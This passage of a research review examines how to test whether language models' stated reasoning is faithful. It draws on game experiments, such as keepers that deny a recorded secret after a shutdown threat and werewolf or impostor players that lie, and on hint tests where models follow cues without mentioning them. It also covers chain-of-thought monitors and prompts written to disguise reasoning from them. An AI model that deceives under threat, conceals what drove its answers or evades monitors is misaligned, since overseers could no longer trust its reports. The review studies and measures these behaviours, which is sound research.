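| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 0.32% | 42.00% |

Denying every candidate is only one way to answer falsely. With four candidates, there are 16 possible sets of answers. If the model has recorded the pear, these sets fall into four patterns.

| Answers across the four copies | Possible sets | False answers in each | Counted as deceptive? |
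|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to the pear only | 1 | 0 | No |
| Yes to one other object only | 3 | 2 | No |
| Yes to several objects | 11 | 1 to 4 | No |
| No to all four | 1 | 1 | Yes |

The metric counts a keeper as deceptive only if it denies having every object. If the recorded object is a pear, a keeper that denies having the pear and claims to have the banana gives two false answers but counts as honest, while one that denies everything gives only one false answer and counts as deceptive. Marioriyad and colleagues describe GPT-4o as perfectly faithful, but its score of zero means only that it never denied every object. Comparing each answer with the recorded object would catch all the false answers, and the logs already contain the data needed.

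### What the denials mean

All three models had a written record of their choice, so they had a secret to lie about. In the sum test, many models without a record denied almost every number. Here, none of the models denied every object when the prompt contained only the rules. The questions were the same under the threat, so an ordinary mistake is also unlikely to explain the denials, and something in the added text caused them.

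However, the model writes its selected object again in each copy. When asked about the pear, it could change the field to "apple" and then truthfully answer no. That would break the rule to keep the object fixed, but it differs from writing "pear" and answering no. The metric uses only the yes-or-no answers, and Marioriyad and colleagues do not report checking whether the recorded object changed.

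The 300 games also come from only ten lists of objects, and 120 of them use the same list of five planets, because five objects have 120 orderings. Weighting the ten lists equally hardly changes the average rates, which become about 25 per cent for Gemini and 43 per cent for Qwen. But the rates differ greatly between lists, from 5 to 54 per cent for Gemini and from 17 to 83 per cent for Qwen. With so few lists, choosing other objects could easily change the overall rates.

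It is less clear whether the rules forbade the lie. The prompt contains no instruction to answer truthfully. Under its rules, the game becomes invalid if the model denies every object on the list, but there is one fewer turn for guesses than there are objects. In an ordinary game with four fruits, the keeper could deny three of them, including the secret one, without breaking this rule, and each forked copy denies only one. The denials do break the usual convention of twenty questions, a game the prompt names, but a model could reasonably have read the written rules as permitting them.

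The threat may also lead a model to role-play. Shanahan and colleagues point out that an AI that turns on people to save itself is a stock character in science fiction, so a model may play that character when a prompt cues it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give an example from another test of honesty in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. They told Gemini 2.5 Pro that it was a secret agent hiding a security breach from the president. The model denied the breach, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked who would write prompts like those in this test, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

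A threat of termination over a fruit-guessing game is not very plausible. The prompt also doesn't say that the selected-object field is hidden from the user, so a model that writes "pear" there and then denies it may not be trying to fool anyone who reads the full reply. Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the threat can override a model's commitment to its choice. Their results support only the narrower claim that adding one sentence to the prompt makes two of the three models much more likely to deny every object.

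An experimenter could narrow down the cause by comparing a prompt that requires truthful answers with one that explicitly allows lies. If the denials disappeared when the rules required the truth, the models had probably treated lying as a legal move. The experimenter could also replace the shutdown threat with an ordinary penalty, such as losing ten points, to see whether the science-fiction cue matters. After a denial, another copy could be told that the game is over and asked for its object. Naming the pear would show that the model could still read its record, but not whether it had been playing a part.

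Marioriyad and colleagues report no analysis of the reasoning field, so their study tests whether models are honest about a recorded choice but doesn't test their stated reasoning. Suppose a model records the pear and then denies choosing it. Its reasoning might explain the answer ("I chose the pear, but saying yes would get me shut down"), contradict the record ("my object is the apple"), or give no reason.

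Comparing the prompts could test whether this reasoning is faithful. Qwen never denied every object when the prompt contained only the rules, but it denied every object in 42 per cent of games with the shutdown threat. If its reasoning for those denials did not mention the threat or the risk of losing, the reasoning would have left out something that evidently affected the answer. Tests that plant hints in exam questions use the same logic.

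In other games, lying is more clearly part of play. In the strategy game in *Age of LLM* (2026), two models can send each other non-binding messages. MiMo 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro bluffed in about half of their messages late in games they were losing, while Gemini Flash 3.5 and Qwen 3.7 Max almost never did. The prompt described the rules and did not tell the models to bluff. Bluffing an opponent is a normal tactic in a war game, though the paper calls it genuine emergent deception. In the game in *The Secret Agenda* (2025), lying is the best way to win. Lies in that game show that a model can deceive when a game rewards it, but they are poor evidence of what it would do when honesty is expected.

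### Asking the speaker whether it lied

Werewolf players are expected to lie, but they also make many honest mistakes, so experimenters need a way to label each statement. In *WOLF*, Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025) had speakers label their own statements across 100 games, each with four villagers, two werewolves, a seer and a doctor. Each player reasoned in a private scratchpad. After every public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether the statement was deceptive and, if so, whether by omission, distortion, misdirection or fabrication. The other players also judged the statement, without seeing the speaker's answer.

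In the results by role, werewolves labelled 56 of their 74 statements deceptive (76 per cent), and villagers labelled 107 of their 150 (71 per cent). Villagers have little reason to lie, so the labels evidently cover much more than lying. Agarwal and colleagues explain that villagers often reported hedging or cautious omissions. The paper's figures also conflict, since the abstract gives a deception rate of 31 per cent for werewolves and 7,320 statements in total, whereas the results by role cover only 324.

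Agarwal and colleagues used the speakers' labels to score the other players as lie detectors. They report a precision of 72 per cent (the share of accusations that matched the speaker's own label), a recall of 48 per cent (the share of self-labelled deceptions that the observers caught) and an overall accuracy of 52 per cent. The counts printed beside these figures give 77, 57 and 57 per cent. The observers did poorly on either set of figures. Speakers had labelled 72 per cent of the judged statements deceptive, so an observer who called every statement deceptive would have been right 72 per cent of the time.

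Low agreement could mean that the observers missed lies or that the labels were wrong, and the experiment doesn't show which. The method is also circular as a test of stated reasoning, because a model's report that it meant to deceive is itself a statement about its reasoning, so an experimenter can't use it to check other such statements. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the explanation attached to each label separates deliberate deception from error, but that explanation is also a statement by the model about its own reasoning.

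### Judging a statement by what the speaker knew

A better standard compares each statement with what the speaker privately knew. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, did this for 2,360 statements by people playing One Night Ultimate Werewolf. This version of Werewolf has only one night, when some players can swap cards, so players may not know their own final roles.

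If *K* is what the speaker knows when making a statement *φ*, the label is

- TRUE if *K* entails *φ*,
- FALSE if *K* entails that *φ* is false,
- NEUTRAL otherwise.

These labels can differ from the truth about the game, as the following cases show.

| Statement | True of the game? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The seer saw a villager's card, which someone later swapped for a werewolf's, and says "She's a villager" | No | TRUE |
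| A werewolf whose card someone secretly swapped for a villager's says "I'm a villager" | Yes | FALSE |
| A villager with no information correctly guesses "He's a werewolf" | Yes | NEUTRAL |
| A werewolf says of its partner, "I don't think he's a werewolf" | No | NEUTRAL |

The seer is honestly mistaken, but the werewolf whose card has changed is lying, even though what it says happens to be true. Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition also counts this as lying, because a knowing falsehood only has to be false as far as the speaker knows.

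The label in the last row is a weakness. Kang and colleagues label all opinions neutral because they can't be checked, even when the speaker means to mislead. But the werewolf knows who its partner is, so it is misreporting its own belief. When a language model makes such a statement, the partner's name is in its prompt, so an experimenter should count the statement as a knowing falsehood.

Kang and colleagues recorded every night action by hand, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro label each statement by checking it against that record and the rules. People checked a fifth of the statements from one of the two sources and agreed with 96.6 per cent of the labels. But about 84 per cent of the statements from that source were neutral, so the labels on the rest could be much less accurate than the overall figure suggests. If all the disagreements concerned the other 16 per cent, about a fifth of those labels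 would be wrong.

The method should work better for language models than for people. A person may have noticed a glance across the table that no annotator recorded, but everything a model has learned during the game is in its prompt. A program can save that prompt with each statement and check the statement against it.

### Why the role is not enough

Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tells of a Lying Machine* that a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken, so it is wrong to treat everything a werewolf says as deceptive, as some experimenters do. They analysed 5,404 public statements from 150 Chinese Werewolf games between 12 models but did not check whether any of them were true, so they describe their findings as differences between roles and make no claim about lying.

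Werewolves and villagers spoke differently, but the differences were hard to interpret. Werewolves used more words expressing certainty than villagers did, but also more expressing uncertainty. They also seemed more emotional, but this depended almost entirely on one word, *tai* ("too"), as in "too much of a coincidence". Five language models guessed the speaker's side from a single statement with 61 to 70 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance. A detector could therefore predict roles well without recognizing any lies.

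*QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) checks individual claims made by Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in a similar game. Five crew members and one impostor move between rooms, and the impostor tries to kill the others without being caught. The players then meet to discuss where they have been and whom they have seen. A language model extracts each claim, and a program compares it with the game's log. In a manual check of 200 claims, 199 had been extracted and judged correctly.

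Over 270 games, 22.1 per cent of the impostors' checkable claims were false. Crew members, who had no reason to lie, got 15.1 per cent of their checkable claims about locations and sightings wrong, even though their prompts recorded where they had been and whom they had met. A statement that contradicts the speaker's own prompt may therefore be a mistake rather than a lie.

The two rates cover somewhat different kinds of claim, but they suggest how common honest errors could be among the impostors' falsehoods. If impostors made mistakes as often as the crew, about two-thirds of their false claims would be errors. Yuan and colleagues instead treat the false claims as lies. Because almost none of the claims were near the truth, they conclude that the models lie crudely, but misremembering a room would produce the same result. To identify lies, an experimenter could ask forked copies of the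 impostor to report its movements truthfully. A false claim is probably a lie if the copies correct it and probably a mistake if they repeat it.

### Faithful reasoning behind a dishonest statement

Suppose a model playing a werewolf writes in its private reasoning, "They suspect me, so I will claim to be a villager," and then tells the others, "I'm a villager." The public statement is a lie, but it follows from the private reasoning, which gives the model's true role and a plausible purpose for lying. The reasoning is faithful if that purpose produced the statement. An experimenter who counted the lie as unfaithful reasoning would penalize the model for explaining itself openly.

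The worrying case is a werewolf that lies in public while its private reasoning gives no sign of the lie. In that reasoning, it might write that it is a villager, or discuss only the other players, while its statements and votes consistently protect its partner. Smith and colleagues warn that researchers who use the chain of thought to decide which statements are deceptive will label all such cases honest. In a game, an experimenter can first identify the lies from the role and other facts in the prompt, then count how many appear in the reasoning.

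A model's final output should be compared with the conclusion of its reasoning, not with every idea it considered along the way. The coding rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compare the output with the model's "settled reasoning" and do not count a lie that the model considered and then rejected. They also do not treat a contradiction alone as enough evidence of deception, since it could come from a typo or a mix-up between options.

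Even if a model's reasoning includes a plan to lie, the plan may not have caused the lie. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, tested this by resampling. One of their five settings is the card game Bluff, in which players put cards face down and announce their rank. A player lies by announcing a rank that doesn't match the cards. The researchers kept the model's private reasoning up to a given sentence, generated 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in a lie. They repeated this at other sentences to find where the lie became likely.

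Across the five settings, a single sentence raised the probability of a lie by more than 30 percentage points in 16.0 per cent of the deceptive reasoning texts from gpt-oss-20b and 58.2 per cent of those from a small Qwen model, with two other models in between. People could usually recognize the change. In a sample of 100 texts, most readers predicted deception for 26 per cent of the texts when they stopped just before the key sentence, and for 79 per cent when they included it.

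A sharp jump in the probability of the lie is good evidence that the written reasoning affected the lie. Without a jump, the probability may have risen gradually, or it may have been high before the model wrote anything. If it was already high, even an openly stated plan could be a justification for a choice the model had already made.

The resampling is reliable only if the deception labels are accurate. In another of the five settings, a model guides someone through a maze and is paid for each instruction. Merrill and Srivastava count any move off the shortest path as deceptive, so a guide that misread the map would also be labeled deceptive. Bluff avoids most of this problem because the player can see the cards it plays, although the game's rules make lying an ordinary part of play.

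## Records, controls and sample sizes

Experimenters need to save every prompt and reply, because they can redo an analysis later but can't recover unsaved text. They also need controls that rule out other explanations for a result, and enough games to tell a real difference from noise.

### What to log

A complete log of a game contains:

- the engine's state after every move, including the secret and any change to it;
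- the exact text each player received before each reply;
- every reply as it arrived, including any that the program could not read;
- the exact model version, the date, the provider and the sampling settings;
- the prompts and outputs of any other model that extracted or judged claims.

The exact version matters because models with the same name can behave differently. In Huang and colleagues' sum test, three 2024 versions of GPT-4o scored 0, 1.085 and 0. Settings also matter, since the version that scored 1.085 answered yes for the number 7 in 60.5 per cent of trials at a temperature of 1 and in 89.5 per cent at 0.1.

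Experimenters can't always choose the temperature or random seed. Joshi ran most models at a temperature of 0.7, but GPT-5 mini accepts only 1.0. The provider of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rejects a fixed random seed, so nobody can replay those games exactly. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, the company's newer models accept only the default temperature. The log should therefore include any setting the provider refused.

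The results should also include unusable replies. OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* warns that a model can spend its whole token limit on hidden reasoning and return no visible text. The interface marks such a reply as incomplete and reports how many reasoning tokens the model used. In Joshi's experiments, the share of replies cut short ranged from almost none to over 80 per cent, depending on the model. If an experimenter drops these turns, the remaining ones may well come from easier positions.

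A model can also make legal moves without stating usable beliefs. When Joshi switched off DeepSeek V4 Flash's reasoning, all its moves were legal and none of its replies were cut short. But only 3.8 per cent of the replies contained a valid set of probabilities, so a calibration score would cover very few of the model's turns.

When the model is the keeper, the log should also show whether its earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation. Anthropic's newer models keep this reasoning by default if the experimenter sends it back unchanged. In OpenAI's example of a multi-step conversation, the interface discards the reasoning after each step.

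### When only a summary is available

Outsiders can't log the raw chain of thought of many leading commercial models. OpenAI does not release it but provides a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summaries. Anthropic states that no setting returns the raw text, that a different model writes the summary, and that its newer models return no summary unless the developer asks for one.

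Developers used to have wider access to models' full reasoning. According to Anthropic's 2025 guide *Extended thinking*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but developers had to contact the sales team to get it from Claude 4 models. To compare with its own models in *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, OpenAI chose outside models whose full reasoning it could read: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a small DeepSeek model and Kimi K2 Thinking.

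A test on summaries of a model's reasoning measures the combined output of two models. If a Mastermind summary leaves out a deduction, the player may never have made it, or the summarizer may have dropped it. If the summary contradicts the guess, the summarizer may have introduced the error. Something that appears in a summary is better evidence than something missing from it. For example, a summary that describes a plan to lie probably reflects a plan in the raw text, because a summarizer is unlikely to invent one, but a summary that mentions no plan is much weaker evidence that the raw text had none.

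Google's *Gemini の思考*, a Japanese version of its guide, tells developers to expect some blocks of reasoning with an empty or absent summary. An experimenter should count these as missing data, because scoring them as reasoning without any deductions would make the model look less open than it was.

Summaries also prevent the most informative tests. The model playing the game never sees the summary of its reasoning, so editing the summary can't change its move. An experimenter can't edit the full reasoning either, because Anthropic returns it only in encrypted form. Nor can they supply edited reasoning as the start of a reply, because Anthropic's newer models don't continue a reply that a developer has begun. Several of these models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, can't be run with reasoning turned off, so an experimenter can't measure how much worse they play without it.

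Asking a model to explain its reasoning in the visible reply does not fully substitute for seeing its hidden reasoning. Anthropic warns that several models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning. Even if the model writes an analysis, it may already have chosen its move in the hidden text, in which case the analysis would be an explanation after the fact.

Experimenters who need causal evidence should therefore use models with open weights. These models can also help estimate what summaries leave out. An experimenter could have another model summarize an open-weight model's raw reasoning, then count how many of its deductions the summary includes. The result would apply to that summarizer and only loosely to a company's own summarizer.

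A test on summaries can support claims about the text users see, for example that the summaries often contradict the model's moves. Such contradictions don't show that the hidden reasoning is unfaithful.

### Controls

A model may fail to find a secret because nobody could have found it from the available information. A solver given only the player's information can test this. In Mastermind, it lists the codes that remain possible. In Regent Chess, Joshi compared a predictor limited to public information with one that had access to the engine's hidden state. Once a transfer was known to have happened, features of the visible position could place the new royal piece among the top three candidates 83.1 per cent of the time, against 37.5 per cent for a naive baseline. But even full access barely helped to predict the near-random timing of the transfers. Flash-Lite's failure to find the piece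 is therefore little evidence of bad reasoning. This control requires an opponent whose rule the experimenter can read.

A model's moves or beliefs may also look good or bad by chance, so experimenters need a random or uniform baseline. The baseline should use the same information about the rules that the model has. When Joshi included the opening moves of Regent Chess, where the rules alone reveal the royal piece, Flash-Lite seemed to do as well as a uniform guess, although its beliefs on later turns were worse.

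An experimenter can test whether a keeper contradicts itself because it lost the secret by stating the secret in every prompt. In Huang and colleagues' Yes-No Game, this helped GPT-4o only slightly, with borderline statistical significance, so losing the secret can't have been the only problem. For a guesser, the experimenter can print the consistent set before each guess. If the guesses improve, the model had trouble deducing the possible codes, and if not, it has trouble choosing among them.

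Relabelling the symbols helps to rule out memorized play. Replacing Mastermind's six colours with six invented signs leaves the logic unchanged, so a model that reasons from the clues should do about as well. If it does worse, it may have relied on familiar games, or the signs may be hard for it to process. A third version with ordinary words, such as fruit names, can help to separate these explanations.

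New rules are a stronger test of memorization, but the model may misunderstand them. The experimenter can check for this by having the model score a few guesses against known codes before play begins. Small changes to the instructions can also matter. In Joshi's experiments, some models' results changed substantially when the instructions stated explicitly which colour the model was playing and that the squares it named must hold an opposing piece.

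A result may also depend on one phrase in a question, so the experimenter should ask each question in several wordings. Because answers to different wordings of the same question are not independent evidence, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its rewordings.

The same method includes a test on two samples from one model, where any apparent difference must be noise. It adapts an earlier method by Kaplan (2026), which also used positive controls, or conditions with a known effect. In a guessing game, the experimenter could create a positive control by pairing some moves with reasoning from unrelated games. A checker that rarely flags these pairs is not sensitive enough to find real mismatches.

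Testing a model on single positions is a poor substitute for testing it on whole games. In Joshi's tests, Flash-Lite gave a valid move and belief 89.3 per cent of the time on isolated positions, but 60.9 per cent in real games.

### How many games

Suppose that one model's guesses contradict its stated deductions on 10 per cent of turns and another's on 15 per cent. An experimenter wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference (the test's power), and accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference when there is none. If all turns were independent, the number needed from each model would be

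*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 680.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent level and 80 per cent power.

Turns from the same game are not independent, because a model that misreads an early clue may repeat the mistake on every later turn. If each game has *m* turns and the correlation between the results of two turns in the same game is *ρ*, the experimenter has to multiply the number of turns by the design effect,

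1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With six turns per game and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 2.5. Each model then needs about 1,700 turns, or roughly 285 games.

Longer games help little, so adding games is more useful than adding turns. With twelve turns each, the experimenter would still need about 245 games, and at this correlation no game length would bring the number below about 205. The experimenter can estimate the correlation from a pilot run, since it may differ greatly between games.

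The analysis must also allow for clustering. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors. To calculate one for a mismatch rate, the experimenter subtracts the overall average from each turn's result, adds up these differences within each game, squares each game's total, and adds the squares. The experimenter then takes the square root of that sum and divides it by the total number of turns. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the ordinary one, a design effect of about nine. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

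Ignoring clusters can make a result look far more certain than it is. Joshi compared how often Flash-Lite's mid-game replies were valid with a hidden royal piece (228 turns) and without one (671 turns), and reports a p-value of 0.0000016 for the difference. An ordinary test that treats every turn as independent gives almost exactly this value. If every game contributed the maximum of 25 turns, a correlation of just over 0.2 between turns in the same game would make the difference non-significant at the 5 per cent level.

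Pairing, which means giving both models the same saved positions, can reduce the number of games needed. Comparing the models position by position removes some of the noise from differences in difficulty. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 between the two models' results would cut the requirement from about 680 independent positions to about 480. The positions no longer match once the models play on and make different guesses.

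Sampling each position several times and averaging the results is a better way to reduce noise than lowering the temperature. Miller advises against lowering the temperature because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. For example, a model that contradicts itself 30 per cent of the time in some position might never contradict itself in that position at temperature zero. Repeated sampling doesn't increase the number of positions, so ten samples from one position still count as one in the sample size.

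Five models allow ten pairwise comparisons, and the more comparisons an experimenter makes, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, corrects for this and calculates clustered standard errors and statistical power.

Detecting large effects takes far fewer games. Baldelli and colleagues played 50 games per condition, which was enough to show that letting gpt-oss-20b keep its reasoning raised its Hangman score from 2 to 94 per cent. But with 50 independent observations per model, an experimenter would distinguish a rate of 10 per cent from one of 15 per cent only about one time in eight.

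### What a count of zero can show

If a model makes no mistakes in 22 trials, its true error rate could still be well above zero. With an error rate of *p*, the probability of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of roughly 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, known as the rule of three. For 22 trials the rule gives about 14 per cent, and the exact bound is 12.7 per cent. To show that the rate is below 1 per cent, an experimenter needs about 300 trials without an error.

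None of the 22 high-confidence captures in Joshi's first batch took the royal piece. Here the zero is a count of successes, so the bound applies to the success rate, which could have been as high as about 14 per cent. The result is still strong evidence of overconfidence, because the model had given each captured piece at least a 50 per cent chance of being royal. If those probabilities had been accurate and the captures independent, the chance of 22 misses would have been less than one in four million.

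Clustering also weakens these bounds. GPT-4o never denied every object in Marioriyad and colleagues' 300 games with a shutdown threat, but those games were reorderings of only ten lists. The rule of three would put the rate of such denials below 1 per cent if the games were independent. If order made no difference, the games would amount to only ten trials, and the upper bound would be about 26 per cent.

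### A reporting checklist

Nwadike and colleagues say that researchers who use written reasoning as evidence should test whether it represents the model's decision process and report the result. Every such report on a game should give the model version and settings, the number of games and turns, the share of unusable replies, and whether the reasoning text was raw or summarized. It should also give the claim that each measure supports.

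| Claim about the stated reasoning | Measure | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Share of deductions that are true of the secret, and share that the clues prove | The solver's rules and the error rate of claim extraction |
| Calibrated | Brier score, or distance from the exact probabilities | A uniform baseline and the number of beliefs at each level of confidence |
| Consistent with the move | Share of moves that fit the stated deductions or are the best response to the stated belief | The rate for random moves and how often repeated answers differ |
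| Causally involved in the move | Change in the move after an edit to the reasoning | Results for unedited copies and for irrelevant edits |

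## Comparison with tests on open-ended tasks

Most research on faithfulness uses exam questions rather than games. Exam questions don't include clues that the experimenter can check a deduction against, so researchers have had to find other ways to detect reasoning that omits or misstates what produced an answer.

### Hint tests

In a hint test, an experimenter asks a multiple-choice question with and without a cue pointing to one of the options. If the model switches to that option when given the cue, the cue probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to Barez and colleagues, one cue in that study was to put the correct answer in the same position every time, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose the option in that position but never mentioned the pattern in their reasoning. When a cue favoured a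 wrong answer, the models argued for it in detail, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, would mention hints that had influenced their answers. The hints included a professor's opinion, fake metadata containing the answer, and a message saying the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't omitting it to be brief. Anthropic also trained a model by rewarding it for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The model learned to choose them more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

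The company later reported that its newer models followed hints too rarely for the test to be useful. In August 2026, other researchers reran it on thirty models, ten of them Anthropic's, and found that all of them still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong. The models were more likely to acknowledge following a wrong hint than a correct one, by a median of 34 percentage points. This gap arose partly because a model may correct its own mistake on a second attempt, without needing the hint. When the researchers removed every question that a model had ever answered correctly without help, the median gap fell to 19 points, but every model still had one. Many of the newest models provided only summaries of their reasoning.

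In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Hints written into the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases. For these cases, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint and depended on it. The share judged faithful ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size barely predicted this share. Young also scored the same cases by searching for phrases about the hint, and sent those without a match to a panel of three models. The table gives the percentage that each method counted as faithful.

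| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| This answer came from unauthorized access to the key | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The methods disagreed most about cases involving a professor's opinion. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), counts 883 cases that only the phrase search and panel scored as faithful, and 2 that only Sonnet scored as faithful. Almost all the disagreement was about whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion or merely mentioned it.

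Young's rate of hint acknowledgement for R1 was 74.8 per cent, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judging criteria were probably looser. In the August 2026 rerun, R1 was also much more open about using hints than in Anthropic's test, except when an older model did the judging. Comparing percentages from different hint tests is therefore not very informative.

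The results also depend on which text the judge reads. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4 per cent of the cases where a model followed a hint, such words appeared only in the reasoning, and in 11.8 per cent they appeared in neither text. The first figure may be too high, because the word lists include "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which long reasoning could easily contain for other reasons.

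Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can omit a hint simply because every explanation is selective. They ran hint tests on three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the reasoning texts failed. Yet when they replaced the failed texts with three dots, the answer often changed (in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model), so the text had affected the answer. When they generated 16 samples from each prompt, the chance that at least one mentioned a hint from a professor rose to nearly 90 per cent for one model, but more samples barely raised the chance for hints in metadata.

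The extra samples are a weak defence, because a user normally reads only one sample of the model's reasoning. If that sample omits the reason for the answer, it doesn't help the user that an unseen sample includes it. The experiment with the dots is more persuasive. It shows that stated reasoning can guide the answer and still omit the hint, so an account that fails a hint test is incomplete, but the rest of it is not necessarily false.

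### Reversed questions

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting a cue in the prompt. They asked models whether X is larger than Y and, in a separate conversation, whether Y is larger than X. A model that answers no to both must be wrong once, and researchers can then compare its two arguments.

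In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It gave the reason that India is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the reversed question, this time on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Across 200 attempts at each question, it answered no to the first 99 per cent of the time and to the second 63 per cent of the time.

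The full experiment tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of questions, with ten answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors fitted a general bias towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13.5 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on had two such pairs, a rate of 0.04 per cent.

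A contradiction shows that the model did not apply one stable line of reasoning to both questions, but it does not show what produced the answers. The order of the names might affect which facts a model recalls, and the model could then reason faithfully from those facts. For the typical model, about half the unfaithful pairs had inconsistent facts but the same argument, so differences in recall could explain them. In another 18 per cent, the model kept its facts and changed its argument, which differences in recall cannot explain. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the bias in the activations before the reasoning began.

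### When the model needs to write

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, asked how early R1 and gpt-oss-120b settle on an answer. They compared three ways of predicting the final answer at successive points in the reasoning: applying a probe to the model's activations, making the model answer immediately (a method from Lanham and colleagues), and having another model read the reasoning so far and report whether it had reached an answer.

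On MMLU, exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before a reader could tell what the model would choose. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe gave one option a probability above 90 per cent throughout. On GPQA Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions, predictions of R1's answer from the probe, the forced answers and the text improved together. The gap between text and internals also shrank for gpt-oss-120b, but it did not disappear.

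Boppana and colleagues call the MMLU reasoning performative. This is a narrower fault than inventing a reason, since the considerations in the text may be real even if the model had already favoured an answer. R1's apparent second thoughts were also at least partly genuine, since steps in which it reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realization were less than half as common when the probe's confidence was high throughout.

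Hint tests on easier questions may understate how faithful a model's reasoning is if the model needs written reasoning only for hard questions. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning. The hints were also easy to use because most of them stated the answer.

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, addresses both problems. METR first showed how much guessing can distort the original test by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet the GPQA questions twice without hints. On the second attempt, the model corrected 16 of its 52 wrong answers. METR therefore switched to difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model then answered correctly with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

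METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer outright, while others required a calculation, such as a software log that set the answer to the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR then had each model solve the clues in 100 variations without writing any reasoning. It classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if the model answered correctly at most 1 per cent of the time.

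The three models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85 per cent of the time, so METR added a prompt that strongly pushed the models to use them. Another model, o3, then judged the reasoning by two standards. The strict standard required the reasoning to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one also accepted reasoning that showed every major step from the clue to the answer.

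In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly failed the relaxed standard, and in those the model may have solved the problem without the clue. By the strict standard, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. A model can pass the relaxed standard while lying about its source. In METR's example, the reasoning works out 8 × 2 + 7 in full but attributes the numbers to a dream. Someone checking whether the model used a clue could tell that it did, but a user who trusted the account would be misled about where the answer came from.

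METR also had o3 read a model's reasoning and answer, but not its prompt, and judge whether the model had used a clue at all. It correctly identified 99.3 per cent of the runs with a clue and 96.2 per cent of those without. It did almost as well on clues so simple that the models did not need to write out their reasoning. Specialists spent 119 hours on prompts meant to disguise the reasoning, including one that had the model think like a caveman, but could not produce runs that escaped detection.

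These rates are impressive but not good enough to find a rare behaviour. If a model used a clue in one run in 1,000, the detector would raise about 38 false alarms for each true one. The test was also easier than real monitoring. The runs with clues used problems the model could not solve, and the runs without clues used problems it could, so o3 may have told the runs apart by their problems.

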